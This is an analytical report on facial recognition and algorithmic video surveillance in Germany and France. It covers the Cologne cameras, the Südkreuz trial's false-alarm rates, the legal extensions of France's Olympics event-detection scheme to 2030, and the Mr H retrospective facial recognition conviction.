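EDRi said in a press statement that Cologne had "deployed facial recognition systems" outside LGBTQ+ venues, places of worship, doctors' surgeries and lawyers' offices. It went further in its foreword to the study, saying that religious and LGBT+ communities in Germany had been targeted with live facial recognition. The study's chapter on Germany does not establish either claim.

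The chapter does establish that state police built a dense camera network in central Cologne, with about 79 fixed cameras by November 2020, including 26 around the cathedral and the station forecourt. Surgeries, law firms and places of worship were in view, and another camera area, Rudolfplatz, has several LGBT+ venues. The students called the cameras "biometric-ready", meaning they could support live facial recognition. They inferred this from the probable supplier, Dallmeier, which said in 2020 that police in at least 19 German cities used its equipment. They describe no case of Cologne police running facial recognition on the footage.

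Capability is still a fair reason for concern, since adding software is easier and less visible than installing cameras. But the students themselves wrote that video surveillance becomes biometric mass surveillance once someone processes the images biometrically, and by that test the Cologne claim is unproven.

The police said they kept recordings for 14 days to preserve evidence in case someone reported a crime. In 2017 they saved footage for this purpose 85 times in the cathedral and station area, which an estimated 200,000 people passed through each day. The students took this as a sign that the cameras were disproportionate. The figure is useful but incomplete, because it leaves out cases in which an officer saw a fight on screen and sent a patrol.

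On 18 January 2021 the Cologne Administrative Court ordered the police to stop filming Breslauer Platz, the square behind the station, and its side streets. It found that crime there was low in absolute terms and that the surveillance interfered unreasonably with the plaintiff's right to control their personal information. The order was temporary and concerned ordinary filming, and the main case was still pending when the study appeared. The order did not cover Rudolfplatz, so the cameras near the LGBT+ venues could stay on.

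There is better evidence of actual use in Hamburg. After the riots at the G20 summit in 2017, police used Videmo 360 software on about 17 terabytes of pictures and video from police cameras, railway stations and private recordings. The city's data protection authority found no legal basis for this and ordered the police to delete the resulting database of faces. In October 2019 an administrative court overturned the order, mainly on procedural grounds. The court also interpreted the requirement that biometric processing be "strictly necessary" to mean something closer to tactically sensible, which would make the safeguard very weak. The police deleted the database in 2020, while the authority was seeking an appeal.

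### The Südkreuz trial

Germany's best-known test of live facial recognition took place at Berlin's Südkreuz station between August 2017 and July 2018. The federal police, the Federal Criminal Police Office and Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, tried three systems. About 300 commuters volunteered to have their photographs on the watch-list. They carried transponders, so the testers knew when they had passed and could count how often the software missed them. The testers also counted how often it mistook other passengers for someone on the watch-list.

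In October 2018 the Federal Interior Ministry declared the trial a success, announcing an average hit rate of more than 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 0.1 per cent. The Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers that later supported the campaign, objected that the ministry had reached its hit rate by combining three systems, although a station would probably buy only one. Accepting a match from any of the three catches more wanted people but also combines the systems' false alarms. The club put the false-alarm rate at 0.67 per cent.

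Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day, ten of them are wanted, and the software finds eight of the ten.

| | At the ministry's upper limit (0.1%) | At the club's rate (0.67%) |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 100 | 670 |
| Correct alerts a day | 8 | 8 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about 7% | about 1% |

A false alarm need not lead to a wrongful stop, because an officer can compare the two pictures first. A hundred alarms a day is about four an hour, which a control room could manage. At 670 a day, officers would have to check one every two minutes or so, and would have good reason to stop taking them seriously.

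The watch-list was also small, with only 300 faces. If each comparison carries the same risk of a false match, a list of 3,000 would raise the ministry's figure of 100 false alarms a day to about 1,000. Newer software makes fewer mistakes, so the 2018 rates are a poor guide to a system bought today. But wanted people are still rare in any crowd, so false alarms could still outnumber correct ones.

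### Germany moves towards legal powers

For a few years the campaign seemed to be winning in Germany. The coalition that took office in December 2021 rejected biometric surveillance in its founding agreement and called for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces. During that government's term, Engel wrote in *Facial Recognition Technologies in the Public Sector* that Germany had not adopted facial recognition widely. Only 53 of 1.6 million court decisions in a legal database mentioned the German word for it. That is hard to reconcile with EDRi's headline that biometric mass surveillance "flourishes" in Germany, although people cannot challenge searches in court if they never hear about them.

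German federal police nevertheless ran more database searches, up from 6,100 in 2021 to about 7,700 in 2022, and the number of people identified rose from 1,300 to about 2,800, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics getting deeper into policing sparking concerns*. The article relied on the activist Matthias Monroy, who was reporting the government's answer to a question from a party in parliament. These are the best figures in the police's favour, because identifications rose from about 21 to 36 per cent of searches, but they don't show how many crimes were solved.

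By 2024, police in Saxony were also using a system of fixed and vehicle-mounted cameras that photographed drivers and passengers as well as number plates. Within seconds, software compared the faces with pictures of suspects in a particular investigation. Berlin investigators borrowed the system for cases against cross-border gangs. Officials used the delay to distinguish the system from live recognition, but this is unconvincing because everyone driving past still had their face scanned, and the AI Act counts short delays as "real-time" so that police cannot avoid its rules this way.

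Two events in 2024 strengthened the case for new powers. In February, police arrested Daniela Klette, a suspected member of the Red Army Faction who had been in hiding for decades. A journalist had already found recent pictures of her through a commercial face search engine that German police were not allowed to use. In August, a man stabbed three people to death at a festival in Solingen. The government proposed letting federal police compare suspects' faces with pictures on the public internet, but the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the states, blocked the bill in October. The coalition that took office in May 2025 revived the idea.

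The Klette case is a strong argument for searching the internet for one named fugitive, but not for scanning crowds. The drawback of an internet search is that the software has to make templates of millions of people who merely appear in photographs online.

Hesse has gone furthest with live facial recognition. The state changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began using it in the district around Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They need a judge's order and may search for missing people, victims of kidnapping or trafficking, and people who pose a terrorist threat.

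## France: the video surveillance law for the Paris 2024 Olympics

France's Olympics law legalised only event detection, also called algorithmic video surveillance. It does not allow live facial recognition of the kind police now use in Frankfurt. Parliament passed the law as a temporary experiment due to end in March 2025. The experiment lapsed for almost a year, but two laws passed in 2026 extended it to the end of 2030.

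### What the law permits

Parliament adopted the law on 12 April 2023, and it is dated 19 May 2023. Campaigners against the video surveillance measure call it "Article 7", its number in the government's bill, but it became Article 10 of the law, as explained in a submission published by La Quadrature du Net (2023). The numbers are easy to confuse because the final law also had an Article 7, an unrelated provision that was struck down by the Constitutional Council, which can review laws before they take effect.

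The government argued that police had more cameras than they could watch. In 2020 the Paris police could draw on 3,762 cameras of their own and 37,800 belonging to others. Under the law, software scans the pictures and alerts an operator, who looks at the scene and decides what to do. A decree of August 2023 lists eight kinds of event that it may flag:

- abandoned objects;
- firearms;
- people or vehicles in a closed area;
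- people or vehicles going against the permitted direction;
- sudden crowd movements;
- overcrowding;
- a person on the ground after a fall;
- fires.

The law made the software available to the national police, the gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the security staff of the railway company SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP. They could use it with fixed cameras or drones at sporting, recreational and cultural events facing a particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. They could also use it around the venues and on the transport serving them. A risk to property alone was not enough, according to the Conseil constitutionnel's commentary on its own ruling, *Commentaire Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023).

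The law forbids facial recognition, biometric identification and automatic links to other personal data. An alert cannot by itself justify a prosecution or a decision about an individual. The prefect, who represents the state locally, must authorise each use, for no more than a month at a time, and give reasons that anyone affected can challenge in court. In Paris this power belongs to the prefect of police, who also runs one of the forces using the software. This is a weaker check than in Hesse, where police need a judge's order.

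### Whether event detection is biometric

La Quadrature du Net's *France becomes the first European country to legalize biometric surveillance* accused the French government of lying when it wrote into the law that the software is not biometric. The group argued that the software constantly analyses and classifies bodies, gestures and gait, which are "unquestionably biometric data". It added that 38 international organisations and more than 40 members of the European Parliament had also criticised the government.

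EU data protection law defines biometric data more narrowly, as data about a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics that allow or confirm that person's unique identification. The Constitutional Council used the same test. Software can tell people apart by how they walk, so gait data can meet this test, but only if the walk is measured in enough detail to single someone out. Counting people on a platform or detecting that someone has climbed a fence does not require that much detail.

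Abandoned luggage is a harder case because the system may have to work out who put a suitcase down and whether that person has left. It can follow someone for a few seconds on one camera without producing anything that could identify them later. But if the software kept a description of their build and clothes to find them again on other cameras, La Quadrature would have a much stronger argument.

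More than 60 members of the National Assembly made a similar point when they referred the law to the Council, arguing that detecting some of the events would necessarily involve biometric data, whatever the law said. The Council answered that the government must choose events that software can detect without such data. This legal condition is sensible, but it does not establish what a given product does with the images.

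On 17 May 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel upheld Article 10 with one formal reservation, that a prefect must end an authorisation as soon as the conditions for it are no longer met. It also sided with critics in accepting that the software adds to the intrusion on privacy even when the cameras are already legal, because automated analysis can extract far more information from the same images.

The government has the better argument on the legal definition for most of the eight events, and "unquestionably" is too strong. The AI Act's definition of biometric data doesn't require unique identification, which supports La Quadrature's position, but the Act's ban on live police use covers only systems that identify people. The group's headline is accurate under the campaign's own, broader definition. The underlying concern remains whichever definition is used, because software can draw police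 attention to someone for lying on the ground without identifying them.

The claim that France was first is about legislation, not use. Eindhoven had already tried similar software, and French cities including Nice and Marseille had bought video analysis software before 2023, while its legality was in doubt. The equipment also came before the law in Italy and Serbia.

### The trial and its results

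Wintics supplied the software to the Paris police, SNCF and RATP. Its competitor Videtics supplied Cannes, the only municipality that took part. Testing began in March 2024 around a Depeche Mode concert at the Bercy arena in Paris and continued at football matches, other concerts and the Cannes Film Festival. Sites during the Games included the Palace of Versailles, a park in La Courneuve and the water sports venue at Vaires-sur-Marne.

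An official evaluation committee that included independent experts and four parliamentarians, but also representatives of the services using the software, reported in January 2025. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) found that the software was less useful during the Olympics than at ordinary events. Automated alerts were less needed because so many police, soldiers and volunteers were on the ground. The Paris police had also had only about four months to calibrate the system, and chose to use it on a fairly small scale.

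This weakens the government's original justification, which was that the Games required the technology. It is a less convincing argument against the software itself, which might be more useful on a normal Saturday night with few officers on duty.

Detection was broadly satisfactory for people entering closed areas, movement in the wrong direction and overcrowding. It was still uncertain for crowd movements and uneven for abandoned objects and firearms. The committee judged it very unsatisfactory for fires and for people who had fallen. Operators benefited most in practice from alerts about closed areas and movement in the wrong direction, which are also among the simplest events to define in an image.

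The software led to few interventions, but the committee called its operational value "limited but real". It said the benefit depended on enough time to train each camera and enough staff to respond to alerts. Operators also could not see why the software had flagged a scene, which made unclear alerts harder to check.

The statistics are difficult to interpret for another reason. There are two basic measures of a detector:

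- precision = correct alerts ÷ all alerts;
- recall = correct alerts ÷ all real events.

Operators can estimate precision by checking each alert, although the committee found that it was sometimes hard to tell whether an alert was correct. Measuring recall requires watching all the footage to count the events the software missed. A system that raised ten alerts for abandoned bags, all of them correct, would have perfect precision even if it missed a hundred others.

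False alarms can also affect particular people. According to *Amendement n° CL513* (K/Bidi and Faucillon, 2026), a proposal by two members of the National Assembly, the abandoned-luggage software in railway stations mistakenly flagged street furniture and homeless people. An operator can dismiss such an alert in seconds, but even without facial recognition, these alerts repeatedly direct the attention of security staff to people who have done nothing except stay in one place.

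The services that used the software were more enthusiastic. According to a 2025 summary from the Sénat, the upper house, the Paris police, SNCF, RATP and Cannes praised the technology. Laurent Nuñez, the Paris police chief during the Games, viewed the trial favourably. His opinion carries weight because his officers worked with the software, but it doesn't make up for the lack of evidence on what the software prevented. Nuñez was interior minister by the time Parliament passed the longest extension.

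The committee concluded that the experiment as it stood did not infringe public freedoms in either its design or its operation. This finding counts significantly against the campaign, although it applies to a small trial with strict limits. The committee also found that the public had been poorly informed. Very few people complained or asked questions, but that is weak evidence of public consent if most of those on camera did not know about the software.

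### From 2025 to 2030

La Quadrature had warned that the government was using the Olympics to speed up a long-standing plan, and promised to fight to keep the experiment temporary. The first attempt to extend it failed. Parliament added an extension to a law on transport security, but on 24 April 2025 the Constitutional Council ruled that the amendment was not even indirectly linked to the original bill. The ruling concerned parliamentary procedure, and the Council did not find that a longer experiment would violate anyone's rights. La Quadrature du Net (2025) cited the ruling in a later submission to the Council.

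The experiment had already expired on 31 March. Outside the experiment's legal framework, live use of such software in public spaces was in principle forbidden unless the purpose was purely statistical, according to *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo* (2024) by the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Police therefore had no legal basis for this kind of surveillance for almost a year, which suggests that the power did not simply continue.

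Reports from both houses of Parliament favoured another trial. The Sénat considered the results too limited to justify either making the system permanent or abandoning it. A report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, also said it was too early to judge. The argument is fair, because a short trial with hurried calibration is a poor test, but it allows weak results to count as a reason for continuing. Nobody has said what result would be bad enough to end the experiment.

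The bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps was the next opportunity to extend the experiment. *Amendement n° CL7* (Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues, 2025), which Socialist members proposed in December 2025, would have deleted the extension, but it failed. The law of 20 March 2026 revived the experiment until 31 December 2027, although it was supposed to help prepare for Games more than two years after that date. In the Assemblée nationale's committee debate, a supporter acknowledged the mismatch but thought the period suitable because an experiment should not go on forever.

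Less than two months later, on 12 May, a bill to bring algorithmic video surveillance into general use reached the Senate (Assemblée nationale, *Étapes de lecture*, 2026). The government meanwhile put a further extension into RIPOST, a broad public order law that also increases penalties for illegal raves. A National Assembly committee deleted the extension in June after the amendment by K/Bidi and Faucillon, who argued that no public or scientific evidence showed the technology worked. In July the government persuaded the Assembly to restore it.

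The government's *Amendement n° 907* (Assemblée nationale, 2026) moved the end date to 31 December 2030 and expanded the places where police could use the software. The original law covered only sporting, recreational and cultural events. The amendment added other events particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, such as an international summit, and buildings or public places on a list drawn up by the interior minister. The government said this would test the technology in more varied and frequent conditions. The wording on events also looks broad enough to include a large political demonstration, if the authorities considered it particularly exposed to those risks.

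RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Council upheld most of RIPOST on 14 August. Article 50 of the published law contains the extension. According to La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026), authorisations at the newly added places can last three months and be renewed for as long as the threat continues. The group pointed out that officials had already judged Taylor Swift concerts and Paris Saint-Germain matches to meet the required level of risk. The minister's list had not appeared by 9 September, so it was unclear how many places the law would affect.

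The warning about permanence has largely come true in practice, though not yet in law. An experiment planned for less than two years could be running more than seven years after it began, in places that have no connection with the Olympics. It still has an end date, and Parliament must pass another law to continue it beyond then. La Quadrature also predicted that the law would open the way to facial recognition. This has not happened under this scheme, because the July amendment kept the ban on facial recognition.

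Continuing to call the system an "experiment" also has a legal advantage for the government. In 2023 the Conseil constitutionnel said that Parliament would have to consider how effective the system had been before deciding whether to make it permanent, and that the Conseil could then review it again. The 2025 evaluation would be weak support for making the system permanent, and another temporary extension postpones that decision.

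### Mr H and the police photograph database

The 2023 article by Jakubowska and colleagues opens with a French case involving a different technology, retrospective facial recognition. After a burglary at a logistics company in 2019, police used it to compare security camera footage with a government database of about eight million facial images. The software returned 200 possible suspects. Police picked out Mr H, and a court sentenced him to 18 months in prison. According to the article, no physical evidence connected him to the burglary, and the court refused his lawyer's request for information about how the system had compiled the list.

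These details come only from the article, an opinion piece that names neither the court nor the date of the judgment. It also does not explain why the police chose Mr H from the 200. A witness, a phone record or a known link to the company would make the conviction look very different. The database is almost certainly TAJ, the national police file on people involved in past investigations.

If the account is complete, the conviction is alarming. The search narrowed eight million images to a list of 200, or one in every 40,000. But even if the burglar was on the list, and nothing else distinguished the candidates, each had only a 1 in 200 (0.5 per cent) chance of being guilty. The burglar might not have been in the database at all. A higher similarity score could make one candidate more likely than the rest, so the defence needed to know how the software had ranked them. The Dutch court that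 acquitted a man in 2019 for lack of other evidence was far more cautious about relying on a match.

Mr H's case is better evidence of serious harm to an individual than anything reported from the Olympics trial. The Olympics law's safeguards also don't cover it, because Article 10's ban on facial recognition applies to the live event-detection software, and police searches of recorded footage come under separate rules.

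In December 2024 the CNIL issued formal notices over the use of BriefCam, a program for analysing recorded video. The Comité d'évaluation reports that the notices went to the interior ministry and six municipalities. Police services did not generally use BriefCam's facial recognition function, but the CNIL learned of one criminal investigation in which they had. The ministry had recognised only in 2023 that the program came under the rules for judicial analysis software, and in some cases it sent the CNIL the required compliance commitments years after officers had started using BriefCam.
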